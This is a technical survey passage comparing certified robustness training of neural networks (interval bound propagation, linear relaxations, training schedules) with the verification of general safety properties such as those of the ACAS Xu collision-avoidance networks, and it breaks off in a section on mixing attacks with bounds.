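# Certified robustness training for neural networks compared with the enforcement of general safety properties

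## What it means to prove something about a neural network

A neural network computes its output from its input using many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets by working through examples. Developers usually test the trained network by running it on new examples and counting the mistakes, but this covers only finitely many inputs. If the network steers an aircraft, its builders would also like to know how it behaves on the inputs they didn't test, and researchers have been trying to prove this mathematically.

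The research has two branches. Certified robustness training produces classifiers that provably keep their answer when someone changes an input slightly. The other branch enforces general safety properties, which are rules an expert writes for a whole class of situations, such as "if another aircraft is dead ahead and closing, do not advise holding course". The branches differ in how they obtain a guarantee. The main questions are what each guarantee protects, what trade-offs it involves, and whether either approach can scale to the large networks now in use.

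In *Safe Predictors for Enforcing Input-Output Specifications*, a paper for a 2019 workshop, Mell, Brown and colleagues (2020) wrote that techniques for certified robustness were beginning to emerge, but that enforcing more general safety properties "remains largely unexplored". They cited two papers on certified robustness and discussed one on general properties, *ART* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2019). They objected that its guarantee holds only once training has finished, and proposed an architecture that satisfies the required property whatever its weights are. How far their remark still holds depends partly on what counts as a general property, so the definitions come first.

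### Properties, and robustness as one of them

Write f for the network. A property, or specification, is a statement of the form

for every input x in A, the output f(x) lies in B.

Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, call the condition that defines A the precondition and the condition that defines B the postcondition, as is standard in program verification. A single input in A whose output falls outside B is a counterexample and refutes the property. A proof has to cover every point of A, and there are usually infinitely many.

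Methods differ in which sets they can handle, and this determines which rules an engineer can write down. Lin and colleagues take A to be a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input, and let B be any combination of linear inequalities on the outputs. Mell and colleagues need B to be convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points of B stays inside B.

Adversarial robustness fits the same form. For an example x₀ with correct class c, A is the ball of all inputs within a distance ε of x₀, in some stated norm such as the largest change to any single pixel, and B is the set of outputs in which class c has the highest logit (the raw score a classifier gives to a class). *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified robustness, restates this as minimising, for each wrong class, the margin by which c's logit exceeds that class's logit over all inputs in the ball. The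 classifier is robust at x₀ if every minimum margin is positive.

Robustness is therefore a special case of a safety property, and the two are sometimes hard to distinguish. The Collision Detection benchmark, which Lin and colleagues use alongside their aircraft experiments, comes with 500 "safety properties", all of which are small balls around particular data points. Robustness differs from general properties in where the input region A comes from. Each example supplies one ball, so nobody has to know what the inputs mean, but the guarantee covers only the neighbourhoods of the available examples. A general property defines its region by the meaning of the inputs (distance, bearing, speed) and covers all of it, including any parts that contain no data.

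Robustness around every possible input requires a different kind of property. Nobody has a label for every possible input, so there is no fixed set B in which the outputs must lie. The property has to compare two runs of the network instead. Whenever x₁ and x₂ lie within δ of each other, each output score at x₁ must lie within ε of the same score at x₂. Singh and colleagues call such properties relational, and they call properties that constrain each run by itself single-execution. Fairness and monotonicity can be relational too, since they also concern how the output changes when the input does.

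*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced one of the first verifiers to handle networks of a few hundred neurons. It checked the two-run version by treating two copies of the network as one larger network. This doubles the number of neurons, and the search is no longer confined to a small ball. Katz and colleagues managed it only on small networks. If a classifier must also give every pair of neighbouring inputs the same class, then on a connected input space it must be constant, because one can walk from any input to any other in small steps without the class ever changing. Two-run guarantees therefore limit how far the scores may move, or let the network abstain near a boundary.

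### ACAS Xu and its ten properties

The standard example of a general property comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first computed a lookup table that maps the state of an encounter to one of five advisories: clear of conflict (hold course), or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The table takes up more than two gigabytes, which is difficult to fit on certified avionics hardware, so they explored replacing it with neural networks.

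The table has seven input dimensions. The developers restricted two of them to fixed values, 5 for the previous advisory and 9 for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and trained one network for each of the 45 combinations. Together the networks take up less than three megabytes. Each has five inputs (distance to the intruder, the intruder's bearing and relative heading, and the two aircraft's speeds), 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers, and five output scores. A ReLU passes a positive number on unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Katz and colleagues point out that earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, and that no number of simulations can rule out a fault somewhere in a continuous input space.

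They stated ten properties. The third concerns an intruder that is directly ahead and getting closer. In the original networks, the lowest score marks the best advisory. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (Leino, Fromherz and colleagues, 2021) reverses the scores to follow the usual convention that the highest score marks the best choice. In that form, the property is as follows.

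If

- the distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet,
- the bearing is between −0.06 and 0.06 radians (within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead),
- the relative heading is at least 3.10 radians (almost exactly opposite),
- the own aircraft flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more,

then "clear of conflict" does not have the highest score.

At those speeds the two aircraft are about a second apart. The rule applies to 42 of the networks. It leaves out the three where the last advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft have at least 60 seconds before they lose vertical separation.

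The rule only forbids one advisory, so the network still has to learn from data which of the four turns to choose. B is the set of outputs where at least one turn scores higher than "clear of conflict". This set is not convex, unlike the set for the robustness condition, which requires class c to score higher than all the others. A method that needs convex output sets therefore has to replace this B with a stricter condition.

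The full list, with the results that Katz and colleagues reported:

| Property | Situation | Requirement | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | Score of "clear of conflict" stays on the good side of a fixed threshold | Held on 41 networks, timed out on 4 |
| 2 | Same | "Clear of conflict" is not the worst advisory | Held on 1, failed on 35 |
| 3 | Intruder ahead and closing | "Clear of conflict" is not the best advisory | Held on all 42 |
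| 4 | Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly | Same | Held on all 42 |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | "Strong right" | Held (1 network) |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away | "Clear of conflict" | Held (1 network) |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | No strong turn | Timed out (1 network) |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, last advisory "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Failed (1 network) |
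| 9 | Intruder nearby, last advisory "weak right" | "Strong left" | Held (1 network) |
| 10 | Intruder far away | "Clear of conflict" | Held (1 network) |

Lin and colleagues and Leino and colleagues both report that 36 of the 45 networks break at least one property and the other nine are safe. They credit this count to Katz and colleagues, whose 2017 paper doesn't give a total. That paper found that 35 networks fail property 2 and one fails property 8. If the network that fails property 8 is the only one that passed property 2, 36 networks have a known failure; otherwise, 35 do. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) and *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) find 34 failures of property 2 instead of 35.

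The exact number matters less than which properties the networks violated. Nearly all the violations are of property 2, and Katz and colleagues report that those turned out to be acceptable: the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so they may rank "clear of conflict" last even for a distant intruder. Property 8 exposed a real defect, a disagreement with the lookup table that simulations had also shown. The count of 36 unsafe networks therefore mostly reflects violations that caused little concern, which shows that the value of a proof or refutation depends on how much the property matters.

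A single counterexample also doesn't show how much of the region violates the property. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* therefore tries to measure the violating part, and reports that for one ACAS Xu network at least 2.35% of the region violates property 2.

These tiny networks were prototypes, but they have become the common benchmark. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 pairs of network and property, some of which had originally taken days to check. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) still runs its experiments on property 2.

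### Training against the worst input

Either kind of guarantee is easy to get on its own but hard to get in a network that is also useful. For example, a network that always outputs "strong left" satisfies property 3, and a classifier that always outputs "cat" is perfectly stable.

Ordinary training looks for weights w that make the average loss L small on the training examples, where the loss measures how wrong an answer is. Robust training replaces the loss at each example with the worst loss in the ball around it:

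minimise over w the average, over examples (x, y), of max { L(f(x′), y) : x′ within ε of x }.

For a general property there is one maximum over the whole region A, and no labels enter into it. Take a distance d that is zero when the output lies in B and grows as it moves away:

minimise over w the ordinary loss plus max { d(f(x), B) : x in A }.

Certified robustness training and the enforcement of general safety properties both minimize, over the weights, a maximum over inputs. Nobody can compute this inner maximum exactly for a sizable network at each of thousands of training steps, but it can be approximated from below or from above.

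Lin and colleagues give an example small enough to work through by hand. A car's radar measures an object's closing speed v and angular position a, and the network scores two actions, "report" and "ignore". Its two hidden neurons compute h₁ = max(0, v + 0.5a) and h₂ = max(0, v − a). The score for "report" is h₁ − h₂, and the score for "ignore" is 0.5h₁ + h₂. For v between 0 and 5 and a between 0.5 and 2.5, roughly an object in front that is not receding, "report" must score higher. The violation is the amount by which the score for "ignore" exceeds the score for "report".

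The input v = 4, a = 1 violates the property by 3.75, so the property is false and the maximum violation is at least 3.75. Algebra shows that the maximum is 6.375, at v = 5 and a = 0.5. Passing lower and upper limits through the network, neuron by neuron, gives an upper bound of 11.875. This bound is too high because it combines the lowest possible score for "report" with the highest possible score for "ignore", and no single input produces both.

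An attack searches for bad inputs, usually by following the gradient of the loss. Any input it finds is real, so the violation there is a lower bound on the maximum, like the 3.75. Adversarial training minimises the loss at the inputs an attack finds. This often makes a network much harder to fool, but it doesn't prove that the network is safe, because an attack may fail only because its search was poor. Certified training minimises an upper bound, like the 11.875. Once the upper bound on the violation reaches zero, the true maximum is also zero and the property holds everywhere in A. If the bound is loose, however, training penalises the network for violations that no input can cause, and Singh and colleagues note that this can considerably lower accuracy on ordinary inputs.

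### Complete and incomplete verifiers

A verifier takes a finished network and tries to determine whether a property holds. It must at least be sound, meaning that it never reports a false property as proved. Some verifiers are sound only with a stated probability, such as 99.9%. When a sound verifier is also complete, its failure to prove a property means that a counterexample exists, whereas an incomplete verifier may fail either because the property is false or because its bound is too loose. A bound as crude as 11.875, for example, could easily fail to prove a true property of a repaired version of the radar network.

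An incomplete method can be made complete by splitting the problem into smaller cases. In the radar example, halving both input ranges and bounding the four pieces separately lowers the worst figure from 11.875 to 9.125, and further cuts would bring it closer to 6.375. Branch-and-bound methods work this way. Reluplex splits on the neurons. Each ReLU is either active or at zero, and once every neuron's state is fixed, the network is linear and linear programming can settle the question. With 300 neurons that could mean 2³⁰⁰ cases, but Katz and colleagues found that after splitting on about a tenth of the neurons, the bounds often fixed the rest. Checking Property 3 on 42 networks took just under eight hours.

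A proof can take much longer when the region is larger. In one robustness test on an ACAS Xu network, a proof for the ball of radius 0.01 around a point took 6 seconds, and a proof for radius 0.1 around the same point took about four hours.

Exact verification is NP-hard, so better algorithms are unlikely to eliminate the slow cases altogether. Katz and colleagues prove this by reducing 3-SAT, a known hard problem, to a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. The network takes the variables as zeros and ones. For each clause, it uses a ReLU to compute 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)), where the q's are the clause's three terms. This equals 1 if at least one term is true and 0 otherwise. A final neuron adds up the results. With n clauses,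 the output can reach n exactly when the formula has a solution. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output can reach n would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, which almost nobody believes is possible.

Using an incomplete verifier does not remove the computational difficulty. Li and colleagues cite a result that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier is guaranteed to certify even a constant fraction of the radius that a complete verifier would. The trade-off between speed and tightness therefore exists in theory as well as in current software.

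The soundness proof for Reluplex assumes exact real arithmetic, but the program that checked ACAS Xu used floating-point arithmetic. Its developers say that the program's safeguards against rounding error do not guarantee soundness.

Fast verifiers give bounds that are too loose to be useful on most ordinarily trained networks. The same is usually true of adversarially trained networks, even where a slow complete verifier shows that a small one is quite robust. Certified training addresses this problem by adjusting the weights so that the fast verifier's bounds become tight enough to prove robustness.

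Robustness results come as two percentages. Standard accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves robustness at a stated radius. Both conditions are needed because a network can be provably stable around an input it misclassifies. The true robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. Certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the network, so a tighter verifier can raise it without any change to the network's weights.

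A general property such as property 3 either holds over its whole region for a given network or fails, so it has no percentage as natural as certified accuracy. Researchers instead count the networks or properties for which the proof succeeded, and report this next to standard accuracy. A network that satisfies property 3 on only 60% of its region has failed it, whereas a certified accuracy of 60% may be a respectable result on images.

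## Training against a computed worst-case bound

The best argument for certified training is that a bound's looseness depends on the network's weights. Two networks can be equally accurate and equally robust while a fast verifier proves far more about one than the other. Because the bound has a gradient with respect to the weights, gradient descent can tighten it in the same way that it lowers any other loss. A crude verifier may then prove nearly as much as an exact one, with a tiny fraction of the computation.

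Several groups took up the idea in 2018. Raghunathan and co-authors bounded the worst case with a semidefinite relaxation, an optimisation over matrices that was practical only for small two-layer networks. Wong and Kolter replaced the network with a linear program and worked with its dual, where any feasible solution gives a valid bound. Mirman and co-authors used geometric shapes from program analysis, and were the first to train a certifiably robust network with plain intervals. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues then found in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) that interval bound propagation (IBP), which uses the crudest of these bounds, could beat the other methods if the training was set up carefully. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes IBP as the core of all recent leading methods,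 most of which now combine it with attacks.

### Interval bound propagation

The method starts from a box in which each input coordinate lies within ε of its original value, and passes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron through the network. For a linear layer with weights W and biases b, let m be the midpoints of the incoming intervals and r their half-widths. The outgoing midpoints and half-widths are

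m′ = W m + b

r′ = |W| r,

where |W| is W with each entry replaced by its absolute value. Uncertainty in an input widens the output by the same amount whether the weight is positive or negative. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the limits l and u simply pass through it:

l′ = max(0, l)

u′ = max(0, u).

The computation takes about as much compute as two ordinary passes through the network. Each step is exact for a single neuron, but the overall bound is loose because the method treats neurons as independent when they share the same inputs.

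The effect appears in a small network with input (0.5, 0.5) and two hidden units, which compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5). The margin for the correct class is the second unit's output minus the first's.

| | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| x₁ − x₂ | −0.2 to 0.2 | −0.3 to 0.3 |
| First unit | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.3 |
| Second unit | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
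| Interval bound on the margin | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 |
| True minimum margin | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The bound is positive at radius 0.1, so the proof succeeds. At radius 0.15 the proof fails even though the network is still robust, because the bound combines the second unit's lowest value, which needs both inputs to be low, with the first unit's highest value, which needs x₁ to be high, and x₁ cannot be both at once. For this network, the interval bound at radius ε is 0.5 − 4ε and the true minimum is 0.5 − 2ε, so intervals certify only half the radius at which the network is robust.

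Halving the first unit's weights makes it compute ReLU(0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂). At radius 0.15, its upper limit falls to 0.15 and the interval bound on the margin rises to 0.05, which is enough for a proof. The true minimum margin is still 0.2, so the change makes the network's robustness at this input provable without increasing it. Certified training makes this kind of adjustment automatically. The adjustment also changes the function the network computes, which can reduce accuracy.

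To turn the bound into a loss, Gowal and colleagues build a set of worst-case logits, with the correct class at its lower limit and every other class at its upper limit. They feed these into the usual cross-entropy loss ℓ and mix the result with the loss on the unmodified input:

L = κ · ℓ(ordinary logits, y) + (1 − κ) · ℓ(worst-case logits, y).

With two classes, the loss ℓ is ln(1 + e^(−margin)). In the original example at radius 0.15, the loss is 0.47 on the unmodified input and 0.60 at the true worst input. At the interval bound it is 0.74, and this is the value that training lowers.

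A change to the last layer tightens the bound with little extra computation. Bounding two logits separately and then subtracting the bounds lets the same hidden neuron take its lowest value in one logit and its highest in the other. Gowal and colleagues avoid this by merging the subtraction into the final linear layer, so that each hidden neuron enters only once. In the radar network of the previous section, this lowers the bound on the violation from 11.875 to 8.875 without splitting the input region, compared with a true maximum of 6.375.

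Their main evidence that networks adapt to the bound comes from verifying the trained networks twice, once with intervals and once with a slow exact solver run under a time limit. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, intervals certified 91.79% of test images at radius 0.3 (on a pixel scale from 0 to 1) and the solver certified 91.95%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the figures at radius 8/255 were 31.56% and 32.04%. The networks adapted less completely at radius 2/255, where intervals certified 44.12% and the solver certified 50.02%.

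Speed was the other advantage. On a small MNIST network, one pass through the training data took 3.5 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training, 8.5 seconds for adversarial training and two minutes for the later, faster version of Wong and Kolter's approach. This allowed Gowal and colleagues to train much larger networks, including one on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. That network certified 6.13% of images at radius 1/255, compared with the 0.1% that guessing among the 1,000 classes would achieve. But its standard accuracy was only about 16%, while an ordinarily trained network of the same design reached 51%.

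*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports that, according to Gowal's group, the group's CIFAR-10 result at 8/255 had needed an extra adversarial training loss. Without that loss, training with interval bounds gave 26.48% certified accuracy, which still beats the 21.78% from Wong and Kolter's approach, but by much less than the original result did.

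### Linear relaxations

Intervals are loose because they forget how neurons depend on the inputs. Linear relaxations keep some of this information. The difficulty is the ReLU, and only where it is unstable, meaning that its input z can be either negative or positive within the box. Over the range from l to u, the graph of an unstable ReLU is a bent line: flat from l to zero, then rising to the height u. The smallest convex region that contains this line is a triangle, whose top edge is

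h ≤ u (z − l) / (u − l),

and whose two lower edges are h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z. Intervals use the whole rectangle between 0 and u instead. A linear relaxation keeps the top edge and a single line below, h ≥ αz for some α between 0 and 1. Every neuron then has bounds that are linear in the neurons before it, and terms with opposite signs can cancel.

In the worked example at radius 0.15, only the first unit is unstable, with l = −0.3 and u = 0.3. Its output is therefore at most 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.15. Subtracting this from the second unit gives

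margin ≥ 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.65,

which is smallest when both inputs are 0.35. The bound there is 0.05, so the relaxation proves what intervals could not. It certifies this network up to a radius of about 0.167, between the 0.125 of intervals and the true 0.25.

CROWN, a widely used relaxation from 2018, sets each neuron's α to 1 if u is larger than the absolute value of l and to 0 otherwise, which keeps the error small. It then works backwards from the output, replacing each neuron with its upper or lower line according to the sign of its coefficient, until only the inputs remain. The lines depend on l and u, which CROWN finds by repeating the whole procedure for every hidden neuron. For L layers of n neurons, this takes roughly L × n times as much computation as an ordinary pass. Zhang and colleagues avoid most of this in CROWN-IBP, which gets the hidden limits from intervals and makes a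 single backward pass from the output. The computation, as a multiple of an ordinary pass, then grows only with the number of classes.

Linear relaxations usually prove more than intervals on ordinary networks, but not always. If α is positive, the lower bound αz falls below zero for negative z, although a ReLU's output and its interval bounds never do. The effect can be very large on networks trained with intervals. Zhang and colleagues trained a four-layer MNIST network this way, and at radius 0.3 intervals certified 89.32% of the images while CROWN certified 34.74%. Certificates from this kind of training therefore depend closely on the bound used in training, so certified accuracy with a single incomplete verifier is a poor way to compare training methods. Gowal and colleagues used the exact solver for this reason.

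### Getting the training to start

Early in training, interval bounds are so wide that the loss gives little useful direction, and training on them at full radius often diverges or produces a useless network. Gowal and colleagues therefore start with a radius of ε = 0, where the worst-case loss equals the ordinary loss, and slowly raise ε to the target. Over the same period they lower κ from 1 to 0.5, which moves weight from the ordinary loss to the worst-case loss. When they removed parts of the method one at a time, they found that the radius schedule was necessary.

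Zhang and colleagues add a second schedule. Their worst-case margin is a weighted average of the interval bound and the CROWN-IBP bound, which is valid because both are valid lower bounds. Training starts with all the weight on the CROWN-IBP bound, while the interval bound is still very loose, and gradually shifts it all to the interval bound. This raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 to 33.06%. At 2/255 they kept the CROWN-IBP bound to the end and reached 53.97%, compared with the 44.12% that Gowal and colleagues had certified with intervals.

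These schedules are slow. One version of CROWN-IBP spent 900 passes through the data just raising the radius, and 2,000 in total. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, traced part of the problem to the random weights with which training begins. If each neuron receives n inputs, one layer multiplies the average interval width by

(n / 2) × (average absolute weight).

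The factor n appears because the widths of all the inputs add up, and the factor 1/2 because a ReLU removes half of the width on average at the start of training. Under Xavier initialisation, a standard method, this product is √n / 4. For the largest layer in Shi and colleagues' experiments, with 32,768 inputs per neuron, it is about 45, and the factors of successive layers multiply. They instead draw the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π) / n, which makes the product exactly 1.

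Shi and colleagues also found that interval training switches neurons off. A neuron whose input is negative throughout the box always outputs zero, so it adds nothing to the width. In the worked example, subtracting 0.3 from the first unit's input would switch it off everywhere within radius 0.15 and make the interval bound exact, at 0.2. But a network with too many inactive neurons loses the capacity to classify well. To counter this, they add batch normalisation after every layer, which rescales the layer's values to a stable mean and spread. While the radius is rising, they also penalise growing intervals and an imbalance between active and inactive neurons.

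Their ablation on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 160 passes through the data, shows how much each part contributed:

| Training set-up | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| Intervals, no batch normalisation | 30.57% |
| Batch normalisation after every layer | 32.99% |
| The same, with the new initialisation | 32.37% |
| The same, with the two penalties but standard initialisation | 33.66% |
| Everything | 34.42% |

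The new initialisation did not help by itself, although it had the neatest theory. Shi and colleagues suggest that its small initial weights reduce the spread of the outputs, which harms the early phase, when training is still close to ordinary training. Well over half of the improvement came from batch normalisation, a standard component that earlier work had used only in some layers. The combined method took about a twentieth of the computing time of the 2,000-pass version of CROWN-IBP.

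### Why tighter bounds often train worse networks

Training with the loosest bound often gives the highest certified accuracy, even though a tighter bound should better approximate the true worst case that training aims to minimise. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) compared five relaxations, using each one for both training and certification. They measured tightness on an ordinarily trained MNIST network by plotting the share of images each relaxation certified at each radius and taking the area under the curve. The table below gives these scores and the certified accuracy of convolutional networks trained with each relaxation at radius 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

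| Relaxation | Tightness | Continuous loss | Low sensitivity | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | Yes | Yes | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | No | Yes | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP bound alone | 2.15 | No | No | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | Yes | No | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | No | No | 70.2% | Out of memory |

DeepZ gives the same bounds as Wong and Kolter's method. hBox uses interval limits at unstable ReLUs but keeps exact linear relations elsewhere, so it is provably tighter than IBP on every network.

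The result for hBox must be due to gradient descent failing to find the best weights. hBox is always at least as tight as IBP, so with the weights that are best for IBP, it certifies at least as many images as IBP does. The best network for hBox therefore cannot be worse than the best network for IBP.

Jovanović and colleagues propose two reasons, and the first is that some bounds jump as the weights change. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1 and a network with one adjustable number w outputs h + 1, where h = max(0, z) and z = x + w. For w between −1 and 1, the true minimum output is 1, and interval bounds give exactly 1. CROWN also gives 1 when w is at most zero. Once w is positive, CROWN switches its lower bound on h from 0 to z, and its bound on the output becomes w. The output bound drops from 1 to 0 as w crosses zero, and the gradient just before the jump does not reflect the drop. A large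 network has many such points. hBox also jumps when a neuron becomes stable and an exact relation replaces the interval.

The second reason is sensitivity, which is how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. If the first layer's weights move a distance δ along the gradient, interval bounds change piecewise linearly in δ. The top edge of the triangle, however, has slope u / (u − l), where u and l both depend on the weights. These slopes are multiplied together across layers, so the bound becomes a fraction of polynomials in δ. Jovanović and colleagues calculate the highest degree this fraction can have. For DeepZ or CROWN on a network with three linear layers of 100 neurons and ReLUs between them, their formula gives 60,000, compared with 1 for intervals. This is only an upper limit on the degree, but it suggests why gradient descent gets stuck in poor local optima.

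The pattern held when they varied the initialisation, optimiser and learning rate, and none of their repaired relaxations beat IBP. Another experiment separated continuity from tightness more cleanly. They deliberately loosened the intervals, either by a constant or by an amount that jumps as the limits move but never exceeds that constant. Training with the constant gave 80.0% certified accuracy on MNIST. The jumping version, which is always tighter, gave 81.8% with few jumps but only 57.0% with very many.

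This shows that enough discontinuity can outweigh tightness, but the two properties don't explain the whole ranking. In the table, they separate IBP from the other four but don't rank those four. The CROWN-IBP bound has both defects, yet it beat hBox, which has only one, on CIFAR-10. The paradox also has exceptions. The CROWN-IBP bound did slightly better than intervals on one network for images of clothing, and the mixed schedule of Zhang and colleagues often beats pure IBP. A safer conclusion is that tightness helps only as far as the optimiser can exploit it. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) still gives favourable optimisation as the reason for training with intervals.

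Interval training makes progress because its optimisation is easy, but that doesn't explain how such a loose bound ends up proving so much. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) measures how far a network has adapted to IBP by dividing the width of the smallest correct output interval by the width that IBP computes. A ratio of 1 means that IBP is exact, and a ratio near 0 means that its interval is far too wide to be useful.

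For a two-layer network without ReLUs, with weights W₁ and W₂, the exact half-width is |W₂W₁| ε and the IBP half-width is |W₂| |W₁| ε. The exact version multiplies the weights before taking absolute values, so paths with opposite signs can cancel. In the worked example without its ReLUs, x₁ reaches the margin by two paths, with weights −1 and +1. These cancel in the exact calculation, but IBP adds their absolute values to get 2. The two paths from x₂ both have weight +1, so both methods give 2. The exact half-width is therefore 2ε and the IBP half-width is 4ε, an exact-to-IBP ratio of 0.5.

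IBP is exact for such a network only if, for every pair of an input and an output, all the paths between them have the same sign. Under this condition, in a network with ten inputs, ten outputs and no zero weights, training can freely choose only 19 of the 100 signs that determine whether each input raises or lowers each output. The network becomes easy to bound because it can no longer compute many of the functions it otherwise could, and Mao and colleagues blame this over-regularisation for the loss of accuracy.

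They prove that interval training raises the ratio in networks without ReLUs, under some technical assumptions, and test the prediction on networks with ReLUs. For a four-layer CIFAR-10 network trained at a perturbation radius of 2/255, the ratio was 0.001 after adversarial training and 0.803 after interval training, while standard accuracy fell from 81.2% to 63.0%. At 8/255, interval training raised the ratio to 0.977, with a standard accuracy of 42.2%. A randomly initialized network has a very low ratio, about 0.056 for two linear layers with 500 neurons between them, and the ratio shrinks exponentially with depth. Rescaling the initial weights, as Shi and colleagues do, scales both widths equally and so doesn't change the ratio.

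More width should therefore help, and more depth should eventually hurt. Mao and colleagues found that certified accuracy on the training images peaked at seven layers and kept rising with width. The gains on test images were small. Doubling the width of an interval-trained CIFAR-10 network raised certified accuracy from 55.85% to 56.18% at 2/255 but lowered it from 34.17% to 33.98% at 8/255. Mao and colleagues nevertheless write that widening helped in every setting.

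The same experiments weaken the case for pure interval training. A method that propagates only a small box, placed where an attack succeeds, reached a ratio of only 0.182 on the four-layer network at 2/255. It still beat interval training on both standard accuracy (75.6% against 63.0%) and certified accuracy (57.7% against 51.3%) when a strong verifier checked the finished networks. Making the bound nearly exact can produce a provable network, but at small radii it appears to sacrifice more accuracy than necessary.

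### What interval proofs can and cannot reach

Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, prove that accurate networks with good interval bounds exist, so a lack of such networks does not explain the accuracy lost to interval training. For any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region and any error δ > 0, there is a ReLU network such that, for every box in the region, interval propagation gives an output range whose ends are within δ of the true minimum and maximum of f on that box. The classical approximation theorem for neural networks is the special case where the box is a single point.

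The computed bound depends on a network's weights as well as on the function it represents. Baader and colleagues give two networks that compute the same function of one input. The function equals 1 for inputs below 0, falls linearly to 0 at 1, and stays at 0 after that. For inputs from 0 to 1, interval analysis gives an output range of 0 to 1.5 for one network and the correct range of 0 to 1 for the other.

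Their proof builds the provable network by cutting f into horizontal slices, each at most δ/2 high, that add up to f. For each slice, they construct a small network from bumps on a fine grid, where a bump is 1 on a block of the grid and falls to 0 before the next grid points. Clipping keeps each slice's output within the slice's height even under interval propagation, so a slice can contribute an error of at most δ/2. If the values of f on a box lie clearly above or below a slice, the intervals for that slice are exact. At most two slices add error to the lower bound and at most two to the upper bound, so the total error at each end is at most δ.

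Mirman and co-authors later proved a seemingly opposite result. As Mao and colleagues summarise it, interval analysis cannot precisely approximate functions with points of non-invertibility. The function |x| has such a point at zero, because x and −x on either side of it give the same output.

No ReLU network can compute |x| and also have exact intervals around zero, where |x| has a fold. On a small range from −t to t, the true outputs of |x| run from 0 to t. A network's output is a weighted sum of hidden units, and its interval upper limit is the sum of each term's separate maximum. Because the output is t at both ends of the range, this sum can equal t only if every term reaches its maximum at both ends. Some hidden unit must therefore already have a fold at zero, with an exact limit of its own. The same reasoning applies to each earlier layer, back to the first. But each unit there receives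 a linear function of x, which has no fold, so the requirement cannot be met.

The two theorems are compatible because they require different levels of precision. Baader and colleagues allow an error δ and may use a different network for each δ. The error can be arbitrarily small, but for a function like |x| it cannot be zero. A robustness proof can usually tolerate this error because it only needs the bound on the margin to stay above zero. If the true worst-case margin is larger than δ, the approximating network still yields a proof. Near a decision boundary, the margin approaches zero and may no longer exceed δ.

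Baader and colleagues conclude that if training fails to find an accurate network with good interval bounds, either the network was too small or the optimiser failed. Their construction lays a grid over the input space. With k points along each axis and d inputs, the grid has k^d points, which is far too many for images with hundreds of pixels. They leave open how small a provable network can be and how hard it is to find one by ordinary training. Mao and colleagues cite a later proof that interval training reaches a global optimum with high probability when the network is wide enough. That would deal with the optimiser, but it is unclear how wide a practical image classifier would have to be, and the small gains from doubling the width do not suggest that current networks are close to wide enough.

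## Combining attacks with bounds in one training loss

Interval training uses the same bound to guide the weights during training and to prove the finished network robust. Only the proof needs a sound bound, because nobody relies on the training loss once training is over. Several groups therefore train with an unsound loss that combines interval bounds with attacks, then run a complete verifier on the finished network. A poor loss can waste a training run, but it can't produce a false certificate. If it underestimates the worst case for an image, the verifier finds a counterexample or runs out of time, and the image doesn't count towards certified accuracy.

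Combining the attack loss with the interval loss should help because the true worst-case loss lies between them. A value in between may be a better estimate than either one. It may also fall below the true worst case, so a low training loss no longer proves that the network is robust.

### How the mixtures work

In the two-unit network used earlier to illustrate interval bounds, the true minimum margin within radius 0.15 of the input (0.5, 0.5) is 0.2, which gives a loss of 0.60. The interval lower bound on the margin is −0.1, which gives a loss of 0.74. An attack that finds the true minimum ends at an input such as (0.5, 0.35).

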